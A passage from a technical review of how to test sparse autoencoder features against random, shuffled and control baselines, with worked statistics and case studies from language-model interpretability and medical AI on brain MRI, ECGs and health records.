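| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probe columns give accuracy on concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without altering other facts about Paris. For the interpretability score, a language model used each feature's description to judge which texts activate it. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

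The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on one-feature probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But those two scores come from different baselines, and none of the three is close to the trained SAE on every measure. Picking the best baseline for each measure also slightly favours the baselines. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

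The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for a classifier because a probe uses only the feature activations. The two versions with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder have learned when to activate their features, but the frozen encoder has not. Its one-feature accuracy is still 0.64, about 60% of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score. This is possible because its features are random combinations of informative activations, and the test picks the most predictive feature out of tens of thousands.

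The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 was not statistically significant, and the probing test is noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on an unchanged SAE from the same layer of the same model. He estimates that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A version of the test that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets can detect differences of 0.004, so it would be better for repeating the comparison.

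### Random language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model's weights and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and found that the SAE features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings".

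A random model has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on its input text. A feature that responds to a particular word can therefore get an accurate description without revealing anything the model has learned. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, several interpretability researchers replied that the result was valid but partly due to the automated procedure that writes and scores the descriptions.

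Another check is to train a second SAE from a different random start and see whether the same feature appears again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for SAEs on a random version of the language model GPT-2, but those features did not recur between training runs. Checking for recurrence can therefore reveal a problem that isn't visible in the description scores.

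### Similar accuracy, worse names

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) shows that random features can match the accuracy of SAE features without being as easy to name. It compares two classifiers that predict from a clinical trial's protocol whether the trial will be completed or stop early. One uses features from an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B activations, and the other uses a dictionary of the same size that multiplies the same activations by random weights. Shen kept the 24 strongest features per token from each dictionary. A logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero then selected 162 features from each.

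The SAE classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on completed and on stopped trials) of 64.8%, and the random-feature classifier had 62.9%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to +4.9 points, so the two may be equally good. To test the names, one language model named each feature, and another tried to pick out the passages that activate it, using only the name. The second model succeeded for 46% of the SAE features and 20% of the random ones.

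The SAE may have had an unfair advantage on names because its 162 features came from a pool of 1,520 that had apparently passed an earlier naming test, while the random ones came from 38,115 unscreened candidates. Another of Shen's tests avoids this problem. Experts had labelled 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as whether the entry criteria mention pregnancy or allergies. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half the trials and scored it on the other half. The SAE detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, and the random dictionary detected 19. Training the dictionary therefore produced features that match human concepts better, even though this hardly improved predictions of whether trials would be completed.

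### Choosing the best of thousands

The second explanation for a good score is luck in choosing the features. Suppose a study has 20 sick and 20 healthy patients, and 10,000 features that are independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher keeps the ten features whose average in the sick group most exceeds their average in the healthy group, and scores each patient by their sum.

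1. For one noise feature, the difference between the two group averages has a standard deviation of √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32.
2. The ten largest of 10,000 such differences are on average 3.35 standard deviations above zero, which is a difference of about 1.06 per feature.
3. After adding up the ten features, the groups differ by 10.6. The standard deviation of the sum within each group is √10 = 3.2, so the groups are 3.35 standard deviations apart.
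4. For two normal distributions that far apart, the AUC is Φ(3.35/√2) = 0.99, where Φ(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *t*.

The score separates these 40 patients almost perfectly and is useless for anyone else. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

| Noise features to choose from | AUC on the same 40 patients | AUC on new patients |
|---|---|---|
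| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Cross-validation doesn't help if the researcher chooses the ten features before dividing the patients into parts. The held-out patients have already influenced the choice, so the AUC stays at 0.99. The solution is nested selection, which repeats the choice in each round using only the patients who are not held out. The expected AUC with noise features is then 0.50. Each round may choose a different ten features, so the result measures the performance of the selection procedure rather than of any one list. If the lists barely overlap, the feature names in any one of them deserve little weight.

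Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease involve the same risk because researchers can measure many proteins at once. *The dangers of data double dipping in assessing the classification accuracies* examines this in simulations and in data from a community study, where models used blood proteins to predict whether a brain scan shows amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. In both, training AUC kept rising as the model used more proteins, while test AUC peaked and then fell. A researcher who relied on training AUC would therefore choose too many proteins and overestimate how well they work.

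A signature that scores well in one group of patients can fail in another. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* describes an algorithm that optimised signatures on one group of patients. Some signatures had hazard ratios above 20 in that group, meaning that patients in one half died at more than 20 times the rate of those in the other, but were uninformative in other groups.

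A single baseline can control for both selection and random features. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* presents 36 genes selected from a pool of 225 linked to survival. As a control, the researchers drew more than five million random pools of 225 genes and applied the same selection procedure to each. Only 1,138 of the resulting signatures, about 0.02%, predicted survival in all three validation groups, and none did so in a fourth. The criteria were stricter than in the breast cancer study, but the contrast suggests that how well random genes predict survival depends heavily on the disease, so a researcher has to measure it each time.

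### Shuffled labels

A permutation test shows what score a procedure gets when the patients' data are unrelated to their diagnoses. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses among the patients, repeats the whole analysis and records the score, and typically does this 1,000 times. If *m* of the 1,000 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is (*m* + 1)/1,001.

The shuffled runs have to include feature selection. In the noise example, choosing ten new features after each shuffle would give an AUC of about 0.99 every time, so the original 0.99 would look ordinary. If the researcher kept the original ten features and shuffled only the diagnoses, the AUCs would be around 0.5, and the original score would look highly significant.

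*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tests whether language models encode geography by comparing each probe with the average of ten probes trained on shuffled targets. Ten shuffles give a rough estimate of chance performance, but the smallest *p*-value they can produce is 1/11, or about 0.09.

### Control tasks for probes

Shuffling labels case by case destroys every link between the input and the label. Sometimes researchers want to remove only one link, so that they can see how much of the score depends on another. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that read a word's part of speech from activations. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. A probe can learn this only by memorising which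 label belongs to which word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo above its word embeddings:

| Probe | Real labels | Random label per word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

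All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large network is also very good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar in an accessible form. Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. The first layer may have done better on the real task only because words are easier to identify from it.

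*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what the control task measures. Its method, prompting a language model for the label, had 74% accuracy on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. By selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but another test had suggested the opposite. The paper points out that even with random labels, the activations still contain the word's identity, so a good control score doesn't come from the probe alone. Selectivity is therefore best read as a measure of how much better a probe does on the real task than on memorising words. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes further by treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

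A more targeted control shuffles the labels only among similar cases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a vector's position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained new probes. All 50 main probes did better than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

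The same method would work for patients. If a researcher shuffles diagnoses only among people of the same age, features that only indicate age will keep their predictive power, so the real score has to exceed what age alone can explain.

### Information the names leave out

A feature can predict well in new patients and still have a misleading name. The ten-finding model for knee X-rays is a concept bottleneck model, a network that has to make its final prediction through named concepts. But it passes these concepts on as numbers, and the number for "bone spurs" can contain information beyond whether there are bone spurs, a problem called concept leakage.

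Suppose bone spurs have no connection to some disease, and the four kinds of patient below are equally common. Two networks estimate the probability of a spur:

| Spur | Disease | Network without leakage | Network with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both networks are always right about spurs. But as a score for the disease, the first network's number has an AUC of 0.5 and the second's has an AUC of 0.75. If the final classifier also has a clean spur variable (1 for yes, 0 for no), it can subtract 0.7 times that variable from the second network's leaky number. This leaves 0.2 for everyone with the disease and 0.1 for everyone without it, so the classifier can predict the disease perfectly even though spurs are irrelevant to the disease.

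Training a network on the concepts and the final prediction together can encourage this, because the network can lower its prediction error by encoding information about the disease in small differences between concept values. Separate training does not adjust the concept values to reduce that error, but a network's uncertainty about a spur may still reflect other things in the image.

The simplest test for leakage is to round each concept value to 0 or 1. In the example, this brings the AUC back to 0.5. However, rounding also removes information that belongs to the concept, such as the size of a spur, so a lower score suggests leakage but doesn't prove it.

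In Shen's classifiers, balanced accuracy averaged over five prediction tasks fell from 73.4% with continuous feature values to 68.7% with values of 0 or 1. Some of that 4.7-point drop may come from losing information that the names don't cover, and some from losing legitimate differences in strength. More features also seem to have been available to the continuous version. Shen uses the 0-or-1 version for explanations because each prediction is then an exact sum of contributions from concepts that are either present or absent.

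Even a feature recorded only as 0 or 1 can mean something other than its name. When Shen's naming test included passages that activate a feature only weakly, the share of SAE features with accurate names fell from 46% to 25%. Many names therefore describe only the strongest activations, but the classifier counts a feature as present even when it is weakly active.

Other tests target the concept values more directly:

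- **Use human labels.** Give the final classifier the radiologist's findings in place of the network's estimates. If it relied on leaked information, its accuracy should fall. It may also fall because the two sets of numbers have different scales, so the classifier should be retrained on the human labels as well.
- **Shuffle within a category.** Exchange the "bone spur" numbers among patients with the same true grade of spur. Any loss of accuracy comes from information that the grade doesn't contain.
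- **Use random concepts.** Assign each patient random concept labels, train the network to predict them and use its outputs to predict the disease. If this works nearly as well as the real concepts, the names explain little of the score.

### How to build a fair control

A random control is informative only if it differs from the tested features in just the respect that matters, so both should have the same number of features. In another of Shen's tests, which predicted how many participants a trial would have, 107 SAE features gave an average error of 363 participants. The random dictionary gave an error of 379 with 107 features and 361 with 408. Comparing only the 107 SAE features with the 408 random ones would make the two dictionaries look equally good, even though the SAE reached about the same accuracy with about a quarter as many features.

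The selection rule should also be the same. If a study chooses the ten most predictive of 10,000 SAE features, comparing them with ten features drawn blindly from the same dictionary mixes the benefit of the dictionary with that of the selection. Comparing them with the ten most predictive of 10,000 random features separates the two. Blind draws test whether the selection rule achieves anything. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked SAE features by how much removing each one harmed the language model. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random. The ranking had selected unusually unstable features, and the researchers traced this to a single direction that dominates the activations. When they removed that direction before training, 73% to 99.5%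 of the top 50 recurred.

The random features should also be active about as often as the chosen ones. If a 0-or-1 feature is active in a share *a* of sick patients and a share *b* of healthy ones, its AUC is 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. If half the patients are sick and a feature is active in 2% of all patients, its AUC is at most 0.52, which it reaches when all of that 2% are sick (*a* = 4%, *b* = 0). A feature that is active in half the patients could reach 1. Random picks from an SAE dictionary can therefore do badly because most features are rarely active. This matters for *GeoSAE*, whose 16 brain-MRI features are the most frequently active ones in their dictionary. A fairer control would match each chosen feature with a random one that has a similar activation frequency.

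One random set can be unusually good or bad, so the real features should be compared with the distribution of results from many random sets. Venet and colleagues used 1,000 per signature. For random dictionaries that need training, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends using the same data and settings as for the real SAE, repeating the training where possible, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. If the study's claim depends on the names, the random features should go through the same naming procedure and the same test of the names' accuracy.

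## How much of a medical model's performance a few features recover

*GeoSAE*, the brain-MRI study mentioned in the discussion of fair controls, compares its 16 features with the full embedding, other 16-number summaries, random features and clinical variables, all on the same patients.

The task is to predict from a single scan which patients with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) will develop Alzheimer's disease. MCI is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that still leaves a person able to live independently. The data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which followed 926 people with MCI. Of these, 343 developed Alzheimer's ("converters") and 583 did not ("stable" patients).

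### From a brain scan to 16 numbers

1. BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain MRI, computes an embedding of 768 numbers at each of its 12 layers. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
2. For each layer, the team trains an SAE with 1,536 features on scans from ADNI. A rule called TopK allows at most 16 features to be active per scan.
3. The team ranks the features of the layer-9 SAE by how often they are active and keeps the top 16.
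4. A logistic regression predicts conversion from those 16 numbers, with five-fold cross-validation.

With ordinary SAE training, only 23 of the 1,536 features at layer 9 ever became active. A feature that never makes the top 16 for any scan gets no training signal, so it never improves. To fix this, the team linked each scan to the 15 scans with the most similar embeddings and added a penalty to the training objective:

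reconstruction error + *λ* Σ *w*ᵢⱼ ‖**a**ᵢ − **a**ⱼ‖²

Here **a**ᵢ is the list of all 1,536 encoder scores for scan *i* before the top 16 are picked. The sum runs over linked scans, and *w*ᵢⱼ is larger when the two scans are more similar. The penalty pushes similar scans toward similar scores. Because the penalty applies to every score, unused features also get a training signal, and 161 features became active.

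### Naming features when everything correlates with age

The team names features by correlating them with clinical variables such as diagnosis, sex, diabetes and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Age gets in the way, because both brain anatomy and diagnosis change with it. The solution is a partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that age can account for:

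*ρ* = (*r*fc − *r*fa *r*ca) / ( √(1 − *r*fa²) √(1 − *r*ca²) )

The three *r*'s are rank correlations between the feature and the clinical variable (fc), the feature and age (fa), and the clinical variable and age (ca). Suppose the correlation with age is 0.5 for a feature and 0.4 for diagnosis. If the feature only reflects age, its expected correlation with diagnosis is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the formula gives 0. If the actual correlation is 0.30, the formula gives 0.10 / (0.87 × 0.92) = 0.13.

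Each feature gets the category of the variable with which it has the strongest partial correlation that is significant after correction for multiple testing. Of the 16 features, five are Alzheimer's-related, six sex-related and five genetic. Without the age adjustment, no feature would count as Alzheimer's-related, because every one correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis.

These names are less informative than "joint space width" because they identify the clinical variable a feature correlates with, not what it measures in the brain. With 1,974 participants, even a weak correlation of about 0.05 can be statistically significant. The team also mapped the four features that best predict conversion to brain regions. Two of them mainly reflect the hippocampus and its surroundings, where Alzheimer's damage appears early.

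The adjustment applies only to the names. The classifier receives the original feature values, which still reflect age, so age may contribute to its score.

### Sixteen features against the full embedding

| Classifier input | Numbers per patient | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, with the added penalty | 16 | 0.746 |
| Beta-VAE | 16 | 0.740 |
| Plain TopK SAE | 16 | 0.737 |
| Principal components | 16 | 0.734 |
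| Image network trained on these scans | The whole scan | 0.729 |
| Full embedding | 768 | 0.687 |
| Age, sex and APOE4 | 3 | 0.643 |
| Random SAE features | 16 | 0.574 |

(A beta-VAE is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and encourages them to vary independently.)

The 16 SAE features beat the full embedding by 0.059. Sixteen principal components, which have no names and need no dictionary, beat it by 0.047. A standard method of reducing 768 numbers to 16 therefore achieves about four-fifths of the gain, and the SAE features beat that method by only 0.012.

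The full embedding probably does badly because there are too few patients to fit it. Five-fold cross-validation trains on about 741 patients, fewer than the embedding's 768 weights. With more weights than patients, a logistic regression with no penalty on large weights can almost always separate the training patients perfectly, whatever their labels, and much of what it learns is noise. Turgeman and Tirer's formula describes the same effect, with irrelevant numbers doing the most harm in small samples. Adding a penalty on large weights, with its strength chosen on the training patients, would test the full embedding more fairly.

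The SAE features may also resemble principal components. The SAE allows 16 active features per scan, and the team kept the 16 that are active most often. If those 16 account for most of the activations, they are nonzero for most patients, and the classifier in effect receives a dense 16-number summary of the embedding.

### The sampling error of an AUC

Whether a difference of 0.012 means anything depends on how much an AUC varies from one sample of patients to another. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for this in 1982. Write *A* for the AUC, *m* for the number of converters and *n* for the number of stable patients:

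SE² = [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / (*mn*)

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random converters both score above the same stable patient, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one converter scores above two random stable patients. The formula needs them because each patient appears in hundreds of pairs, so the pairs are not independent. They are approximately

*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

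For the 16 SAE features:

1. With *A* = 0.746, *A*² is 0.557, *Q*₁ is 0.595 and *Q*₂ is 0.637.
2. The three terms in the numerator are 0.2, 13.1 and 47.1, which add up to 60.4.
3. Dividing by 343 × 583 = 199,969 gives 0.000302, and the square root is 0.017.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.71 to 0.78, much wider than the ±0.002 that *GeoSAE* gives for the same score. The ±0.002 can't be the variation between the five test folds either, because each fold has only about 69 converters, which would give its AUC a standard error of about 0.04. It is probably the variation between repeated runs on the same 926 patients, which doesn't measure how much the score would change with different patients.

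The interval for one AUC doesn't settle whether one method beats another. Both classifiers are tested on the same patients, so a sample with many easy cases raises both scores, and part of the error cancels out in the difference. How much depends on the correlation *r* between the two AUCs across samples:

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* SE₁ SE₂

For the SAE features and the principal components, this gives:

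| Correlation *r* | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval around 0.012 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | −0.037 to 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | −0.022 to 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | −0.003 to 0.027 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.001 to 0.023 |

The advantage over principal components is statistically significant only if the correlation is above about 0.94. Two summaries of the same embedding could well be that correlated, but checking requires each patient's two scores. The 0.059 gap to the full embedding is significant even at a correlation of 0, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

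A simple way to make the paired comparison is to draw 926 patients at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then compute both AUCs on that draw and record the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) uses 2,000 such draws to compare foundation models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

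### Two scores for the same embedding

The introduction of *GeoSAE* gives an AUC of 0.749 for the 16 features and 0.732 for the full embedding, which differ from the numbers in its table. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which affects the embedding's AUC much more than the features'. With the introduction's numbers, the full embedding is about as good as 16 principal components, and the features' gain over it falls from 0.059 to 0.017, leaving little improvement to explain.

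The team also chose the layer using the outcome it wanted to predict. Prediction of conversion peaked at layer 9, so the team used that layer for the main comparison, which covers the same 926 patients. If all 12 layers were equally good and chance moved each layer's AUC independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best layer's AUC would be about 0.016 too high. That is more than the gap between the SAE features and the principal components. The competing 16-number summaries may have benefited too if they used the same layer, but the team chose that layer based on how well the SAE features performed.

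The same concern applies to the SAE's settings. The paper reports seven variants that change the dictionary size, number of active features or penalty strength, with AUCs from 0.722 to 0.743. Their average is 0.734, the same as for principal components. Some variants were deliberately extreme, so the average is not a fair estimate of the method's performance, but it suggests that the ranking at the top of the table depends on the choice of settings. Nested selection of the layer and settings would remove the advantage gained from choosing them.

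### When was the scan taken?

The team used each person's latest scan, and the paper mentions no rule excluding scans taken after an Alzheimer's diagnosis. If some converters already had the disease when they were last scanned, the classifiers were partly detecting existing disease, which is easier than predicting it.

Such a leak could change the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, predicted deaths from coded health records, using a small model that reads a patient's tests, drugs and diagnoses in order. A full record may contain events near the end of life, such as an order for comfort care, that give away the outcome. They compared full records with shorter windows that avoid this problem:

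| Patients | Part of the record | All SAE features | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients (INSPECT) | Everything | 0.929 | 0.811 |
| Outpatients (INSPECT) | One year, to predict death within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | Everything | 0.997 | 0.975 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | Everything | 0.998 | 0.967 |
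| Intensive care (eICU) | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 |

The SAE features did better in all three comparisons on full records and worse in all three on the shorter windows. On the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV, they did worse than even a simple count of the codes in the record, which had an AUC of 0.864. A likely reason is that an SAE keeps a few strong signals and discards many weak ones, which works well when a single event is enough to predict the outcome but less well when the prediction depends on many weak signals.

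These classifiers used the whole dictionary of 3,072 features, and the outpatient comparison on the shorter window included only 41 deaths, so we can't use these results to estimate how much a leak would have helped 16 brain features. They do show that an advantage for SAE features can disappear when the data are cut off at a sensible date. Repeating the brain study with only scans from before conversion would directly test whether a leak helped those features.

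### What the random and clinical baselines leave open

The random features' AUC of 0.574 is weaker evidence for the chosen 16 than it looks, because the chosen features are the most active ones and a rarely active feature can't predict much. A random draw of 16 from the 161 active features includes only one or two of the chosen 16 on average, and about one draw in six includes none. The classifier on random features labelled 94% of stable patients correctly but found only 11% of converters, as one would expect if its inputs were zero for most people.

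This also weakens a second control, which *GeoSAE* takes as confirmation that its method separates Alzheimer's from other illnesses. Thirteen features that the team named after other illnesses, such as diabetes and depression, had an AUC of 0.507, compared with 0.720 for the seven Alzheimer's-related features. The difference may come from how often the features are active, since five of the seven are among the 16 most active features and none of the 13 are. The six sex-related features in the top 16 would make a better control because they are also often active. Removing the Alzheimer's-related features lowered the AUC by only 0.017, so most of the performance doesn't depend on them.

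The clinical baseline of age, sex and APOE4 has an AUC of 0.643, and the 16 features clearly beat it. However, 11 of the 16 features are named after sex or genetics, and all of them correlate with age, so they may partly repeat what is already in the patient's file. No model in the table combines the features with the three clinical variables, so we can't tell how much the scan adds for a doctor who already knows those variables.

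The team also applied the SAE, without retraining it, to a second cohort from the Australian AIBL study. The features were active to a similar degree in both cohorts, with a correlation of 0.97. But only 11 people with MCI in AIBL developed Alzheimer's, so the team didn't test prediction. With 11 converters and about 80 stable patients, an AUC of 0.746 would have a standard error of about 0.09 and a confidence interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.92.

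### Recovery percentages and the coin flip

Medical studies often summarise this comparison as a percentage. Wesp and colleagues report that, for CT and MRI images, ten SAE features recover 87.8% of the full embedding's performance. They use two foundation models: BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. The labels are anatomical, and the test images come from three institutions that contributed no training data.

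The full BiomedParse embedding has an AUC of 0.907. If 87.8% is a plain ratio, the ten features have an AUC of 0.878 × 0.907 = 0.796. But an AUC starts at 0.5, not 0. A coin flip would "recover" 0.5 / 0.907 = 55% of the embedding's performance, so a plain ratio makes any small feature set look better than it is. The corrected version counts only the part above chance:

recovery = (AUC of the few features − 0.5) / (AUC of the full embedding − 0.5)

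For BiomedParse, the few features recover 0.296 / 0.407, or 73%, of the embedding's performance above chance. This ratio has the same form as Garg's *U*, but uses a coin flip as the floor and the embedding's score in place of the ceiling.

The correction makes a larger difference for DINOv3. The table below again assumes that the published percentages are plain ratios:

| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
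|---|---|---|
| AUC, full embedding | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| AUC, all features of the best SAE | 0.818 | 0.848 |
| AUC, ten features | 0.796 | 0.751 |
| Plain ratio, ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| Above-chance recovery, ten features | 73% | 61% |

Most of BiomedParse's loss comes from replacing the embedding with SAE features, and cutting the dictionary to ten features lowers performance by only another 0.02. For DINOv3, the cut to ten features lowers performance by about 0.10, more than replacing the embedding does. (The ten features may come from a different SAE than the one in the row above, so the split is approximate.) DINOv3's features were also easier to name in the test described earlier. Both results would make sense if its features are narrower, because a feature that responds only to abdominal CT is easy to describe, but ten such features cover less of the body than ten broader ones.

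Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. These SAEs reached AUCs of 0.606 to 0.651, which is 67–72% of 0.907, or 26–37% of its margin above chance (0.5). A network with random weights still passes on some of its input's brightness and shape, which is enough to recognise some anatomy. The random-weight scores are for whole SAEs, so they don't show what ten random features would achieve, but the ten trained features still score well above them.

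These results are limited evidence about diagnosis because the dataset covers normal anatomy and excludes pathological cases. Large organs take up much of an image and look broadly alike in different people, whereas a small tumour may affect only a few pixels. Ten features that are enough to distinguish a chest from an abdomen might therefore recover very little of a model's ability to find disease.

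The corrected percentage also depends on how well the researchers fitted the classifier on the full embedding. By the same formula, the 16 brain features recover 132% of the embedding's above-chance performance using the figures in the table in *GeoSAE*, and 107% using those in its introduction. Since the features are computed from the embedding, a recovery above 100% means that the classifier on the embedding did not use some of the information in it.

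### One feature or sixteen in heart recordings

Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *CADENCE*, come closer to diagnosis. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a foundation model for ECGs called CSFM and tested it on 16 diagnostic labels, such as atrial fibrillation. The average AUCs were:

| Classifier input | AUC | Above-chance recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Full embedding, 768 numbers | 0.929 | 100% |
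| Best single SAE feature for each diagnosis | 0.88 | 89% |
| Best single number in the embedding for each diagnosis | 0.78 | 65% |
| All 8,192 SAE features | 0.946 | 104% |

One feature per diagnosis recovers most of the model's performance, much more than one number from the embedding does. This is plausible because some heart conditions have a single distinctive sign, such as an early, unusually wide beat.

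Two things favour the SAE features, though. Duan and colleagues picked the best feature for each diagnosis on the same ECGs they used to score it, and the dictionary had more than ten times as many candidates as the embedding. They also took each SAE feature's highest value across the ECG, but averaged the embedding. CSFM splits each ten-second ECG into 1,200 pieces, each covering a tenth of a second in one of 12 leads. An abnormal beat that lasts 0.3 seconds appears in at most 48 of them, or 4%, so averaging nearly removes its effect. As in the language-model studies, a fair test would give the full embedding a pooling method that can pick out the important moment.

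Duan and Qiu avoid the first problem in *ECG-InterpBench*, which covers CSFM and five other ECG models. There, a subset of the training ECGs determines which features to use, and the test ECGs come from other patients. The targets are 49 measurements and waveform descriptions, such as heart rate and the duration of the main spike in each heartbeat. The scores are average correlations between prediction and target, so chance is close to 0. These are the results for CSFM and for ECG-JEPA, the model whose top 16 features retained the largest share of the full embedding's score:

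| Input | CSFM | ECG-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 0.651 | 0.726 |
| All SAE features | 0.536 | 0.645 |
| Top 16 SAE features | 0.410 | 0.535 |
| Top 4 SAE features | 0.341 | 0.430 |
| Best single number in the embedding | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Best single SAE feature | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Best single random feature | 0.190 | 0.290 |

Across the six models, 16 features kept between 62% and 74% of the full embedding's correlation, but only about 38% to 54% of its explained variance, which is the square of the correlation. The best trained feature kept 40% to 47% of the full correlation. The best random feature, taken from a dictionary of the same size with random weights, kept a surprisingly high 29% to 40%.

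In all six models, the best single number in the embedding beat the best single SAE feature, the opposite of the result in *CADENCE*, even though both studies include CSFM. The type of target probably explains part of this, though the two ECG studies also select and pool features differently. A diagnosis is either present or absent, which suits a feature that is usually zero and sometimes large. Heart rate varies among all patients, and a feature that is zero for most of them can't distinguish a rate of 60 from a rate of 75. Sainsbury and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their SAE features predicted length of hospital stay less well than the full embedding did, even on complete records, where they had predicted deaths better.

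Duan and Qiu's comparison does not include 16 principal components or the 16 best numbers in the embedding. In the brain study, principal components came within 0.012 of the SAE features. In the ECG study, single numbers from the embedding beat single SAE features, so the 16 best might also beat the top 16 SAE features.

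## Whether the features still work on other patients

Most of the medical scores so far come from patients in the same study as the training data. A diagnostic test also has to work at other hospitals, where the equipment, sample handling and patients differ. A few named features could have an advantage over the full model there, even if they score lower on patients from the original study, because they give the classifier fewer ways to rely on one hospital's quirks.

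### Why a small set may transfer better

Suppose a blood test gives two independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1 among sick people and among healthy people. The first reflects the disease, and sick people score 1 point higher on it than healthy people at every hospital. The second reflects how long a sample stood before processing. At hospital A, samples from sick people stood longer and score 1.5 points higher on the second measurement. At hospital B, all samples stand equally long, so the groups don't differ on it.

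The best linear classifier for hospital A weights the measurements by these differences, 1 and 1.5. Its scores separate the groups by √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.80 standard deviations at hospital A, but only by 1/1.80 = 0.55 at hospital B. The formula from the example with noise features, AUC = Φ(separation/√2), gives:

| Measurements used | AUC at hospital A | AUC at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.65 |
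| Disease only | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Standing time only | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The disease measurement alone is the worst choice at hospital A and the best at hospital B. Cross-validation at hospital A would lead to rejecting it, because standing time predicts the diagnosis as well in the held-out patients as in the training patients. More patients from hospital A wouldn't help. An external cohort from hospital B exposes the problem because standing time isn't linked to the diagnosis there.

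A classifier that uses few features can still fail on other patients. One that uses only the standing time, for example, fails completely at hospital B. The advantage of a small set depends on choosing features whose link to the disease is stable, and feature names can help with that choice if someone recognises "standing time" and removes it. In most of the language-model tests described earlier, probes on a few SAE features transferred worse than probes on all activations.

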